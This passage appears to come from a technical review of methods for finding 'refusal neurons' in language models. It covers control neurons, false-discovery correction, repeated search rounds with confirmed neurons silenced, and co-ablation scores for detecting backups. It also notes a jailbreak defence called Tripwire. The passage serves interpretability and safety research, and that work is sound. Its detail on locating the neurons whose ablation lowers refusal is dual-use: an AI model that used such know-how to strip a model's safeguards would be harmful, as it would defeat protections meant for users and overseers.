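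Models that write out their reasoning before answering need different treatment, because their first token belongs to the reasoning. The researcher could read the score where the answer begins, but if the intact model wrote the reasoning, this would miss any effect the neuron has on it. In at least a sample of the ablations, the ablated model should generate the reasoning again.

### Comparing candidates with control neurons

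Replacing almost any activation changes the output slightly, so a small fall in the refusal score proves little. To find out how large a fall to expect from an arbitrary neuron, Li and colleagues draw 300 control neurons from outside the candidates and patch them in the same way. They sample more controls from layers with more candidates. Each candidate's result is then expressed in standard deviations of the control results:

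$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu_{\text{ctrl}}}{\sigma_{\text{ctrl}}}$$

Suppose the controls lower the refusal score by 0.0005 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and ablating one candidate lowers it by 0.009. Then

$$Z = \frac{0.009 - 0.0005}{0.002} = 4.25$$

Li and colleagues convert $Z$ to a p-value by assuming that the effects of irrelevant neurons follow a normal curve. The p-value is the area under the curve above $Z$, which is about 0.00001 here.

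Even when controls are matched to candidates by layer, the patch may change their activations by different amounts. The screen selects candidates whose activations differ between harmful and harmless queries, so replacing those activations with a harmless average usually changes them a lot. A typical control's activation differs less, so the same replacement barely changes it. A candidate might therefore show a larger effect than the controls just because the patch changed it more. To test this, a researcher could choose controls from the same component with similar output weights, then shift each control by as many of its own standard deviations as the patch shifts the matching candidate.

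The $Z$ statistic also does not reflect how much a neuron's effect varies between queries. A neuron whose ablation lowers the refusal score by 0.009 on every query gets the same $Z$ as one whose ablation lowers it by 0.45 on five of the 250 queries and not at all on the rest. The second neuron might not be found with a different set of queries. Repeating the test on two halves of the queries would reveal such neurons. When Liu and colleagues selected neurons from two random halves of their prompts, 47 of the top 50 were the same.

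The controls also provide a rough check on the screen, since none of them passed it. If several clearly lower the refusal score, the screen is missing refusal neurons. But if none of the 300 has an effect, that does not show the search is nearly complete. With a sample this small, refusal neurons could still make up as much as 1% of those the screen rejected (with 95% confidence), or 10,000 in a million.

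### Correcting for 500 tests

If none of the 500 candidates affected refusal, about 25 would still have p-values below 0.05. Li and colleagues deal with this by using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the neurons declared positive. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

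$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

Every neuron up to that rank passes. Here $m$ is 500 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, so the limit rises by 0.0001 with each rank. The table gives the limits for the controls in the example.

| Neurons passing | Largest p-value allowed | Lowest $Z$ | Smallest fall in refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 3.72 | 0.0079 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 3.09 | 0.0067 |
| 34 | 0.0034 | 2.71 | 0.0059 |
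| 76 | 0.0076 | 2.43 | 0.0054 |

For 76 neurons to pass, the 76th smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.0076, and about four of them could be expected to be false positives. The neuron with a $Z$ of 4.25 would pass even if no other candidate did. A neuron that lowers the score by 0.006 would pass as one of 76 but not on its own, so whether it passes depends on how many strong neurons are tested with it.

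The correction only needs to cover the 500 neurons tested, because the test supports no claims about the other million. Even with a low false discovery rate, the search may have missed most of the refusal neurons. The rate also applies only to the hypothesis that the p-values test. Li and colleagues test whether ablating a neuron lowers refusal more than ablating a control does, so they limit false claims about that effect. *Tripwire* uses the same procedure to limit false claims that a neuron's activation differs between harmful and benign prompts, and reports that the two distributions differ on almost every neuron.

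### Relying on a normal curve

The p-values are accurate only if the controls' effects follow a normal distribution. The alternative is an empirical p-value, calculated by counting the controls with an effect at least as large as the candidate's, adding one, and dividing by 301. It makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it cannot be lower than 1/301, or about 0.0033. The neuron with a $Z$ of 4.25 has a p-value around 300 times smaller than this minimum, and the difference comes entirely from assuming normality.

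With 500 tests, the limit reaches this lowest possible p-value only at the 34th rank, so the test would confirm either at least 34 candidates or none. In some later rounds, Li and colleagues confirm far fewer than 34 neurons, so those confirmations depend on the fitted curve. Confirming a single neuron empirically would take 9,999 controls and about 2.5 million runs.

The true distribution may well have a longer tail than a normal curve, because ablating most neurons has almost no effect, while ablating a few has a large one. Suppose 2% of irrelevant neurons lower the refusal score by at least 0.0054 when ablated, instead of the 0.76% that the curve predicts. Then as many as ten of the 76 confirmed neurons could be false positives, or 13% instead of 5%.

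Outliers among the controls can cause the opposite error. If one of the 300 controls were a refusal neuron that lowered the score by 0.05, it would raise the control standard deviation in the example from 0.002 to about 0.0035. The candidate's $Z$ would fall from 4.25 to 2.4, and the candidate would no longer pass even as one of 76. Because every candidate is compared with the same controls, an error in the standard deviation affects all 500 p-values.

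Both problems would show up in a plot of the control effects against the fitted curve. In the example, about two of the 300 controls should lower the score by 0.0054 or more, so eight would suggest a problem. Researchers can also run a fresh set of random neurons through the whole test as if they were candidates. If many pass, either the p-values are too small or the screen has missed refusal neurons, and larger samples of queries and controls could help show which.

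### The candidates left untested

Li and colleagues test only 500 of the 1,800 to 2,300 candidates that pass the screen. They choose these 500 by ranking the candidates on differences in activation, which may be a poor guide to the effect of ablation.

Comparing pass rates at the top and bottom of the 500 candidates would show whether the limit matters. Suppose 15% of the 500 pass overall and 10% of the last hundred do. The search would then show no sign of having run out of refusal neurons, and if the rate stayed at 10%, another 1,500 candidates would contain 150 more. If almost none of the last hundred passed, stopping at 500 would be easier to defend. Researchers could also test a random sample from the rest of the list, or all of it. Testing 2,000 candidates and 300 controls would take 575,000 runs, less than three times as many as now.

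The limit also affects how to interpret a second round. After researchers silence the confirmed neurons and remove them from the list, candidates that ranked just below 500 can move up and be tested for the first time. Some newly confirmed neurons may therefore have been detectable in the first round, rather than being backups that became important only after the others were silenced.

### Other ways to choose candidates

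Other studies of refusal and safety neurons make different assumptions when they choose candidates, and most test them only as a group.

| Work | What the ranking needs | What it ranks by | Neurons ablated singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1,800 queries with full responses | difference in activation between refused and answered queries | 500 |
| *Tripwire* | 600 prompts | how well activation separates harmful from benign prompts | none |
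| Chen and colleagues | a model before and after safety training, and 200 prompts | change in activation after safety training | none |
| Liu and colleagues | 16 harmful prompts in two versions | change in activation times direct effect on refusal | a few |

*Tripwire* is a defence against attacks that get models to answer harmful requests. It ranks neurons in 79 to 92 seconds per model. After the significance test, it removes neurons that are also strongly active on general knowledge questions, then takes the top 1,000 or 2,500. The researchers test these neurons by holding them at their average values on harmful prompts and measuring how many attacks succeed and how useful the model remains. *Tripwire* attributes doing less damage than probe-based selection to its false-discovery control and its filter for general-purpose neurons. But most of its comparisons are between a short list and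 a much longer one. The lengths are closest in Llama-2-7B, where the model's usefulness score was 4.31 when *Tripwire*'s 2,503 neurons were tested and 4.23 when 3,589 probe-selected neurons were tested. The false-discovery control also can't contribute much to the selection if almost every neuron passes the significance test.

Comparing a model before and after safety training makes it unnecessary to label queries. Chen and colleagues measure how much each neuron's activation differs between the two versions across all the tokens of a response, so they do not rely on the first token alone. But the comparison makes sense only if a neuron has the same role in both versions. They ensure this by training their own models with a method that rescales activations and leaves the underlying weights unchanged. Developers often retrain all the weights, and Chen and colleagues say they do not know how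 this would affect the neurons they found.

Their ranking carries causal information, since groups of 20,000 neurons lower down the list had rapidly diminishing effects on safety. But the neurons may not be specific to safety. When the researchers trained models to be helpful instead of harmless and ranked the neurons again, about 15,000 appeared in both sets, so many of them may respond to either kind of preference training. The comparison with random groups shows that the 20,000 neurons matter together, but it cannot show which ones contribute nothing.

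Liu and colleagues use the ranking method that needs the least compute. They run each harmful prompt twice, once with its key words slightly misspelt, and record how much each MLP neuron's activation changes. They multiply that change by how strongly the neuron's output weights promote refusing openers over complying ones. The whole process, including about 150 further runs for testing, takes under ten minutes for a model with 4 billion parameters.

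The output weights capture only a neuron's direct effect, so this ranking favours late layers. All of the top 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B are in the last seven of its 36 layers, whereas Li and colleagues find most of theirs in middle layers. The models differ, but the difference in methods alone could produce such a gap. Liu and colleagues also applied their ranking to six behaviours unrelated to refusal or flattery, including arithmetic and the choice of language. Ablating the top-ranked neurons did not suppress any of the six in Qwen3-4B. The ranking produces top neurons whether or not they affect the behaviour, so only ablation can show whether they do.

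## Repeating the search with the found neurons silenced

Tests on the intact model cannot find a backup neuron that has little effect while its primary neuron is working, even with more queries or controls. Li and colleagues therefore run their full search three times, each time silencing the neurons they have already confirmed. The first round finds only 38–78% of the final set, and they describe the neurons found later as backups that dominant neurons had masked. But neurons can also appear in later rounds for other reasons, so the counts alone do not show which ones are backups.

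### What changes from one round to the next

Before round two, the researchers silence every neuron found in round one by fixing it at its safe-input mean for the rest of the search. They run the modified model on the queries, label its responses, record new activations and fit new probes. They then test the top 500 candidates against 300 new controls, correcting for multiple testing only within that round. Round three does the same with the neurons from both earlier rounds silenced. Confirmed neurons cannot become candidates again, so the three sets do not overlap. The search stops early if a round has fewer than 20 refusals to learn from.

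Both the screen and the ablations need repeating because a backup neuron can be dormant in two ways. Its activation may stay low until the primary neuron is silenced, so only a screen of new activations would add it to the candidate list. Or it may be active all along while later layers don't use its output. It could then be on the list from the start, but only a new ablation would reveal its effect.

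New labels also change the data, because a query that the model stops refusing after round one drops out of the refused group, and later rounds use only the remaining refusals. Suppose the hypothetical neuron that responds to a single topic has a Cohen's $d$ of only about 0.25 because that topic accounts for 90 of 900 refused queries. If silencing the first set ends 300 refusals on other topics, the neuron's $d$ rises to about 0.36, although its activations and role have not changed.

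### How many neurons each round found

The table gives the counts for refusals of harmful text.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total | Share found in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76 | 22 | 7 | 105 | 72% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34 | 10 | 4 | 48 | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55 | 26 | 11 | 92 | 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50 | 10 | 13 | 73 | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 30 | 3 | 100 | 67% |
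| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50 | 55 | 25 | 130 | 38% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60 | 11 | 11 | 82 | 73% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 43 | 21 | 13 | 77 | 56% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64 | 29 | 30 | 123 | 52% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 40 | 1 | 10 | 51 | 78% |

Li and colleagues use Qwen2.5-VL-7B as their example, where the number of neurons found falls steeply from round to round. But in four of the ten models, the search found at least as many neurons in round three as in round two, and in Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking it found more in round two than in round one.

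The counts for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking are the oddest. Round two confirmed one neuron, and round three, with only that neuron added to the silenced set, confirmed ten. That neuron may have been masking the effects of the other ten, but an unlucky draw of controls in round two would produce the same pattern. A single control with a large effect can make nearly every candidate fail, and many could then pass when compared with the next draw.

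### What a later-round neuron might be

Some neurons found in later rounds may have been missed earlier only because they ranked too low to be tested. Each round tests at most 500 candidates, so removing the 76 neurons confirmed in Qwen2.5-VL-7B makes room for 76 more. About 15% of the first 500 passed, and at that rate the new candidates would supply 11 or 12 of the 22 neurons found in round two. Their true rate is probably lower because they rank lower, but the new probes can also reorder the list and bring in other candidates. In Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking, round one made room for 50 candidates and round two confirmed 55 neurons, so at least five of those had already failed in round one unless the order of the list changed.

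A neuron that narrowly failed in round one might pass in round two because the controls are different or because the new probe gives its weight the required sign. Ordinary variation in the controls is unlikely to explain many such cases. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the threshold for passing was a $Z$ of about 2.43 in round one, when 76 neurons passed, and about 2.85 in round two, when 22 passed. If control effects are normally distributed, replacing one set of 300 controls with another typically changes a $Z$ of this size by less than 0.2. Larger changes are plausible if either set contains an outlier.

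The search could also find a counterweight in a later round. Ahmad and colleagues reversed the core's signal, which made such neurons switch from opposing refusal to supporting it (one in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9). The fixed value that Li and colleagues use should only stop the opposition, so a counterweight would pass the test only if it also received evidence of harm by another route and used it to support refusal. Suppose it lowers the refusal score by 0.012 in response to the primary and raises it by 0.008 in response to other signals. Its net contribution is −0.004 in round one and +0.008 in round two, when the researchers would confirm it as a refusal neuron. But it isn't one in the intact model, where it makes refusal less likely.

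The scale of the refusal score can also make a neuron's effect grow between rounds without any compensation inside the model. If "Sorry" leads "Sure" by 6 logits and they are the only possible first tokens, ablating a neuron that contributes 0.1 logits lowers the score by about 0.0003. If silencing other neurons has cut the lead to 2, the same ablation lowers the score by about 0.011, roughly 40 times as much. The new controls partly correct for this, because their effects grow in the same way and the candidate's $Z$ may hardly change. Comparing raw effects between rounds doesn't correct for it, so a researcher should compare logit gaps as well.

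Finally, the neuron may be a real backup. The later rounds are a weak test of this because they measure a neuron's effect only after silencing, which combines any importance it already had with what it has gained. Gong and colleagues tested ways to pick out the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small's name-mover circuit. Ranking heads by their effect after removal of the name movers gave an AUROC of 0.758, and subtracting each head's effect in the intact model raised this to 0.941. Li and colleagues exclude the neurons they have already confirmed, which removes the strongest of the old effects, but weak or untested ones remain.

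### Checks that could separate the explanations

Three checks would do most of the work. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Repeat search, nothing silenced | Repeat search, random neurons silenced | Effect in the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | misses it | misses it | near zero |
| Untested in round one | finds it if the list reaches it | finds it if the list reaches it | clearly positive |
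| Borderline in round one | may find it | may find it | positive, near the cut-off |
| Counterweight | misses it | misses it | negative |
| Side effect of disturbing the model | misses it | may find similar neurons | any |

To rerun the search without silencing, the researcher takes the confirmed neurons off the candidate list but leaves them active in the model. The rerun also needs new controls and new probes, as a normal second round does. If it finds about 20 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the 22 found in round two are weak evidence of backups. If it finds only two, silencing is probably the reason round two found most of its 22. Several reruns would show how much the number varies by chance.

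Silencing random neurons tests whether any disturbance of the same size would produce new finds. The random neurons should match the confirmed ones in number, layer and component, and the replacement should change their activations by as much, or it would barely change the model. Gong and colleagues used a strict version of this control for attention heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing those sets gave an AUROC of 0.40 for the known backups, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the backups responded specifically to the loss of the name movers.

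Of the three checks, measuring each later neuron's effect in the intact model takes the least computation. If a neuron already failed in round one, the researcher has this result. Any other neuron needs 250 runs, one per harmful query. No model has more than 80 later-round neurons, so testing all of them would take at most 20,000 runs, a tenth of the computation for a full round. A backup neuron should have a near-zero effect, but so could a neuron found by chance or one that matters only because silencing disturbed the model, so this check works best alongside the other two.

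Li and colleagues report none of these checks, but their searches on harmful images include an accidental version of the rerun without silencing. In Qwen3-VL-32B, round one of the image search confirmed no neurons, so round two tested the same model with nothing silenced, and it confirmed one. In three other models, round two confirmed no neurons, so round three tested the same model as round two, and it confirmed five neurons across the three models. Silencing cannot explain why these six neurons failed in one round and passed in the next. They make up a third of the 18 neurons that the image searches found after round one. The share may be smaller for text, where many more neurons pass, but repeating the search on an unchanged model can clearly find new neurons.

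### Where repetition works and where it cannot start

A repeated search can find a backup only if the first round can find its primary. In both toy models below, refusal collapses only when the researcher ablates both neurons. In the left-hand model, neuron A is a primary and neuron B is a dormant backup that restores 98% of A's contribution. In the right-hand model, A and B are equal, and either is enough to produce refusal.

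| Refusal score | Primary and backup | Two equal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Both active | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| A ablated | 0.932 | 0.950 |
| B ablated | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Both ablated | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Ablating the primary lowers the score by only 0.018. The controls lower it by 0.0005 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002, so the primary has a $Z$ of 8.75 and passes easily. Once the researcher silences the primary, ablating the backup lowers the score from 0.932 to 0.050, so the researcher can find the backup in round two, which was not possible in round one. The primary's effect only has to be detectable for the search to start. If the primary is the only neuron to pass, it has to lower the score by at least 0.0079, which it does as long as the backup restores less than about 99% of what the primary contributed.

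If neurons A and B are equal, silencing either one alone has no effect because the other compensates. Round one therefore confirms neither, and both stay active in every later round, even as other neurons are found and silenced. A search can find neurons in several rounds and still miss a pair that could sustain refusal by themselves. To find such a pair, a researcher would have to ablate candidates in groups, or restore them one at a time in a model where many are ablated.

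Gong and colleagues use a toy model with a perfect backup to prove that no score built from activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can distinguish the backup from an irrelevant component. The backup restores everything the primary supplied, but all three measurements are identical for the two components until the primary is removed. Removing the primary distinguishes them, but Gong and colleagues assume that the researcher already knows which component is the primary. A search that ablates one component at a time would not find the primary either, because the backup fully compensates for its removal.

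Silencing a whole batch can hide backups as well as expose them. Suppose a backup in a late layer gets its information about harm from a neuron in an early layer, and round one confirms both the early neuron and the backup's primary. Silencing both removes the primary but also cuts off the backup's input, so round two doesn't find the backup. Repeating round two with only part of the confirmed set silenced, such as the neurons from later layers, could reveal the backup.

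### When to stop

Li and colleagues aim to find every safety neuron, but they stop after three rounds regardless of how many the third one finds. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the counts fall by about two thirds each time, a fourth round might find two more neurons. The last round found 30 neurons in Gemma-4-31B and 25 in Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking, and the counts for these two models show no sign that the search was nearly finished. Their totals are better read as the number of neurons found in three rounds than as the size of the refusal mechanism.

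The limit of 500 candidates makes it harder to tell when the search is complete. If the ranking stayed the same, three rounds in Gemma-4-31B would test only 593 different neurons, because each round would add only as many as the previous one confirmed. At least 1,200 candidates on the first list would remain untested. New probes presumably change the ranking and widen the search somewhat, but later rounds could still keep finding neurons just because they reach candidates that earlier rounds didn't test. Testing every candidate in round one would remove this ambiguity.

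The rule about 20 refusals guards against having too little data, and the text searches probably never came near that threshold. Joint ablation of the final sets lowered refusal of held-out harmful queries by at most 33 percentage points, so most models should still have refused hundreds of the 900 queries in round three. The threshold is also low, because an 80/20 split of 20 refusals leaves 16 for training each probe and four for estimating a neuron's average activation on refused queries.

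An empty round is not a safe signal to stop either, because four image searches found no neurons in one round and some in a later round. It would be better to compare each round with a rerun in which the latest batch stays active, and to stop when silencing that batch no longer leads to new finds. Another option is to measure refusal on held-out queries after each round and stop when silencing a new batch no longer lowers it. Li and colleagues report the combined effect of silencing the whole set but not what each round added, so a reader cannot tell whether the 30 neurons from Gemma's last round mattered. Researchers should choose their stopping rule before they see the counts.

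### False positives over several rounds

The correction for multiple testing limits the false discovery rate to 5% within each round, but the final list combines three rounds. In *The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, Zrnic, Jiang and colleagues (2019) simulated applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% to successive batches of hypotheses and found that the overall rate could rise well above 5%. For example, if there is nothing left to find, each round still has a 5% chance of confirming something, and anything it confirms is false. Over three such independent rounds, the chance of ending up with an entirely false list is about 14%, and over 20 rounds it is 64%.

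To control the overall rate, Zrnic and colleagues choose the level $\alpha_s$ for each round $s$ so that the following estimate stays below the target:

$$\sum_s \alpha_s\,\frac{R_s^+}{R_s^+ + \sum_{r \neq s} R_r}$$

Here $R_r$ is the number of neurons confirmed in round $r$, and $R_s^+$ is the largest number that round $s$ would confirm if one of its p-values were zero, usually one more than it actually confirmed. With the counts for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a level of 5% in every round, the estimate is 0.05 × (77 + 23 + 8) / 106, or 5.1%. For a search that confirms one neuron in three rounds, it is 10%. Because round one confirms so many neurons in the text searches, repetition alone adds little to their error rate, but it matters for the image searches.

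The guarantee behind this estimate requires the p-values of irrelevant neurons to be independent. Li and colleagues compare all 500 candidates in a round with the same controls, so the candidates' p-values are correlated. Zrnic and colleagues offer a version of the guarantee that allows this correlation within a round but still requires independence between rounds. A repeated search can violate that requirement because the same irrelevant neuron can be a candidate in all three rounds and have three chances to pass.

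A simpler precaution is to run each of the three rounds at a third of the 5% level, about 1.7%. The overall rate cannot exceed the sum of the rates in the separate rounds, so it would stay below 5% if each round's guarantee held. That still depends on accurate p-values, which are least reliable in the later rounds. In 19 of the 20 later rounds, Li and colleagues confirmed fewer than the 34 neurons needed for a test that does not assume a normal distribution.

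Even with perfect error control, second-round results can be misinterpreted. Each p-value comes from testing whether ablating a neuron lowers refusal in a model whose first set of neurons is already silenced. A neuron can be a true positive in that model and have no effect in the original one. Researchers should therefore state which model each claim applies to, and retest the final list in both models with new queries and controls.

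### Working further from the original model

By round three of their search in Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking, Li and colleagues have silenced 105 neurons. Some of the remaining neurons may matter only in this altered model, which nobody uses. Rushing and Nanda observed that ablating one attention head slightly raises or lowers the direct effects of many later neurons, so a small increase doesn't show that a neuron is a backup. Drawing new controls in the altered model partly accounts for this, since it shows how much arbitrary neurons matter there.

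Li and colleagues checked the residual stream only for single-neuron patches, so a repeated search must check it again at the start of every round, on harmful requests and with all the confirmed neurons silenced. The researcher should also read some of the responses, because the refusal score relies on refusal wording that silencing may have changed. GPT-4o can catch the new wording when it labels the responses, but the ablation test doesn't include this check.

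Releasing the silenced neurons in small groups would show how much of the silencing a later-found neuron's effect depends on. If the effect disappears when the researcher releases two or three particular neurons, those are probably the ones it backs up. If the effect fades only gradually as the researcher releases more neurons, it is harder to say that the later-found neuron replaces any in particular.

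### A repeated search that found no backup

Repeating a search does not always find something new. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how four language models choose between animate and inanimate nouns. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" is likely to be followed by a person such as "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a cause such as "storm". They ranked the connections between components with a gradient method, then took the smallest set of top-ranked connections in each model that could restore at least 85% of the difference in preference between two such prompts.

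The researchers removed this circuit and searched the remaining connections again. In every model, the best new circuit restored less than 0.05% of the difference. But the original circuits were large, with 7–13% of all connections in three of the models, so removing one might have removed its backups too. They therefore repeated the test after removing only the 20 highest-ranked connections, and the best new circuits restored between 1.6% and 5.6% of the difference.

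When Punzo and colleagues ablated those 20 connections and left everything else in place, only 1.4–5.6% of the difference remained, so the second search had little left to find. A strong backup would have preserved much more of the difference. Ablating any of the other groups of 20 they tested from the top 200 left at least 58% of it intact. Most refusal, by contrast, survives the loss of the neurons Li and colleagues confirm, so there is still something for a later round to find, whether or not it consists of backups.

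The contrast may be partly due to where the important connections lie. One of the highest-ranked connections was from the input to the first MLP, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. Later components cannot easily compensate for information that never reaches them. The refusal neurons Li and colleagues found are mostly in the middle layers, where other components may already have received the signal of harm.

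Punzo and colleagues note that their test does not rule out distributed redundancy. A backup might consist of a much larger set of connections, or show up only with different data or a different measure of success. Their animacy search also looked for a compact circuit that could restore the behaviour, while Li and colleagues accept any neuron whose ablation lowers refusal clearly more than a control does. A repeated search by this looser standard might have found something in the animacy models too.

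## Finding backups by how much their effect grows

A neuron selected in the second round of a repeated search may have gained importance when researchers ablated the first set, or it may have mattered all along. To distinguish these cases, conditional co-ablation, which Gong and colleagues developed for attention heads, measures the effect of ablating each candidate with the first set intact and again with it removed. It then ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows.

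### The score

Let $z_0$ be the intact model's logits for the next token and $z_M$ the logits after ablating a set $M$. For a candidate $u$ and a primary set $S$, the two ablation effects are

$$\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}$$

Each is a list of logit changes, one for every token in the vocabulary. The score is the growth in the size of that list:

$$\text{growth}_u = E(\delta_{u|S}) - E(\delta_u), \qquad E(v) = \text{mean over prompts of } \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2$$

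Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ in the intact model, and $\bar v$ is the average change, weighted by those probabilities. $E$ is therefore a weighted variance, and this weighting is called Fisher weighting. Adding the same amount to every logit does not affect $E$, since it doesn't change the probabilities. Tokens that the intact model would almost never produce have little effect on $E$.

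Both measurements use the intact model's probabilities, so growth, unlike a change in the refusal score, is zero for a neuron that contributes 0.1 logits in both states.

Suppose the only possible tokens are "Sorry", with probability 0.9, and "Sure", with probability 0.1. Then $E$ is 0.09 times the squared change in the gap between their logits. The table lists five invented components. A positive effect means that the component supports refusal.

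| Component | Effect on gap, primaries present | Effect on gap, primaries removed | Size before | Size after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.36 | +0.36 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equally important in both states | 2 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Counterweight that eases off | −2 | −1 | 0.36 | 0.09 | −0.27 |
| Opponent that becomes a supporter | −2 | +1 | 0.36 | 0.09 | −0.27 |

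Before the removal, the backup's effect is the same size as the irrelevant component's, and afterward it is the same size as the effect of the component that always mattered, so only ranking by growth puts the backup first.

The last two rows show a weakness of squaring, which discards the direction of an effect. A component that starts to support refusal can get the same score as one that merely opposes it less. This may affect real backups, such as the head that Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw switch from hurting the task to helping it. On the name margin alone, this head's squared effect would shrink from 0.13 to 0.06. A component that opposes the behaviour more strongly after the removal would wrongly get a high score.

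### Why scores from the intact model can fail

The first proposition is the result mentioned earlier, that scores from the intact model cannot distinguish a perfect backup from an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues prove it with a model that has a primary path, a backup $b$ and an irrelevant component $n$:

$$z = z_{\text{rest}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

The primary path supplies $q = 1$ when present and $q = 0$ when removed. The backup's activation $a_b$ is 1 normally and 0 when ablated. Either the primary path or the backup can contribute $w$ to the logits. Component $n$ also has an activation of 1, but nothing downstream uses it.

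When the primary path is present, the bracket equals 1 for any value of $a_b$, so ablating $b$ changes nothing. Ablating $n$ also changes nothing. The gradient for $b$ is $(1-q)w$, which is zero, and the gradient for $n$ is also zero. The two components therefore have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects. When the primary path is removed, the bracket equals $a_b$, so ablating $b$ removes all of $w$, while ablating $n$ still does nothing.

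The proposition covers only those three measurements of one component at a time. Other information from the intact model can still help identify backups. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their output strength rose and fell with that of the name movers, which identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.93. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the correct name gave 0.96, but that requires knowing what a name mover does, and nobody has a comparable description of a refusal neuron.

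### Growth as a sum of interactions

The second proposition states what the change in effect contains. Let $\delta_M = z_0 - z_M$ be the joint effect of ablating a set $M$, and suppose the removed set consists of two primaries, $s$ and $t$. The interaction between the candidate and one primary is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects leave unexplained:

$$I_{us} = \delta_{us} - \delta_u - \delta_s$$

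The interaction among all three is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting the single effects and the pairwise interactions:

$$I_{ust} = \delta_{ust} - \delta_{us} - \delta_{ut} - \delta_{st} + \delta_u + \delta_s + \delta_t$$

Adding the three interactions that involve $u$ cancels most of the terms:

$$I_{us} + I_{ut} + I_{ust} = (\delta_{ust} - \delta_{st}) - \delta_u = \delta_{u|S} - \delta_u$$

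The change in the candidate's effect therefore equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed set. This also holds for larger sets. The number of interactions doubles with each added primary, but the researcher still needs only the two ablations of $u$.

Suppose any one of $s$, $t$ and $u$ can sustain a 6-logit lead for "Sorry". Ablating one or two of them changes nothing, and ablating all three removes the lead. The interactions of $u$ with $s$ and of $u$ with $t$ are both zero, but the three-way interaction is 6, so testing $u$ with each primary separately would miss it.

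These interactions have the opposite sign to the $I$ defined earlier for removing and restoring a neuron. They are positive when components compensate for each other and negative when one depends on another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who derived an equivalent decomposition, paired the heads that steer the name movers with the earlier heads that supply those steering heads with information, and found negative interactions in all 36 pairs. Positive and negative interactions can cancel, so a component's effect may show no net growth even if the component interacts strongly with individual primaries.

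### Recovering the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects. They removed the three name mover heads and ranked the other 141, eight of which are documented backups. The table gives the AUROC for three measures of importance, averaged over four samples of 96 prompts.

| Measure of importance | Intact model | After removal | Growth |
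|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, whichever measure the researcher uses. The Fisher weighting adds less, since an unweighted sum of squared logit changes already gives 0.905. Using the pairwise interactions alone took twice as many model evaluations and gave 0.927, so higher-order interactions added little in this circuit.

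Even with an AUROC of 0.941, the top eight heads included only four of the eight backups, and the top 20 included about six. On average, about eight of the 133 other heads ranked above a given backup. With the same AUROC in a search of a million neurons, about 59,000 irrelevant neurons would rank above a given backup neuron. A neuron search would need a much better ranking or a strict test of the top-ranked neurons.

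The benchmark also favours methods that use measurements taken after the removal, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups that way. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second set of five target heads using only the intact model. These heads attend to the correct name and have weights suited to copying it, but contribute little to the output. Growth had an AUROC of 0.983 for identifying them, compared with 0.444 for single ablation, so the way the original backups were labelled does not explain the result.

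The ranking depends on removing the right components. Removing matched sets of other heads instead gave an AUROC of 0.40. Adding unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUROC more gradually, to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four. An incomplete set did no harm, since removing only one name mover still gave 0.94. For refusal, this suggests starting with a short list of the primary neurons identified with the most confidence, rather than every neuron that passed a round.

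Holding the normalisation divisor at its intact value raised the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept most of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero, so the two groups overlapped less.

### The freezing test

A component's effect can grow after the removal without that growth helping the model. Gong and colleagues therefore take the test they used on the known backups, freezing heads at their intact outputs after removing the primaries, and apply it to the heads that each ranking selects. Freezing leaves the heads' usual contribution in place and prevents only their response to the removal. For a set $X$ and a name margin $m$, the loss is

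$$L(X) = m(\text{ablate } S) - m(\text{ablate } S,\ \text{freeze } X)$$

| Frozen heads | Loss of margin | Documented backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| All eight documented backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Top eight by growth | 0.90 | 4 |
| Top eight by effect after removal | 0.03 | 1 |
| Eight random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |
| Top eight by similarity of activation | 1.97 | 3 |
| Top eight by GradDrop in the intact model | 1.36 | 0 |

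The heads whose effect grew most caused a loss of 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, although the random result varied widely (standard deviation 0.37). This is evidence that their response helps preserve the margin. But the heads on the GradDrop list caused a larger loss, and none of them is a documented backup, so a large loss does not show that heads are backups.

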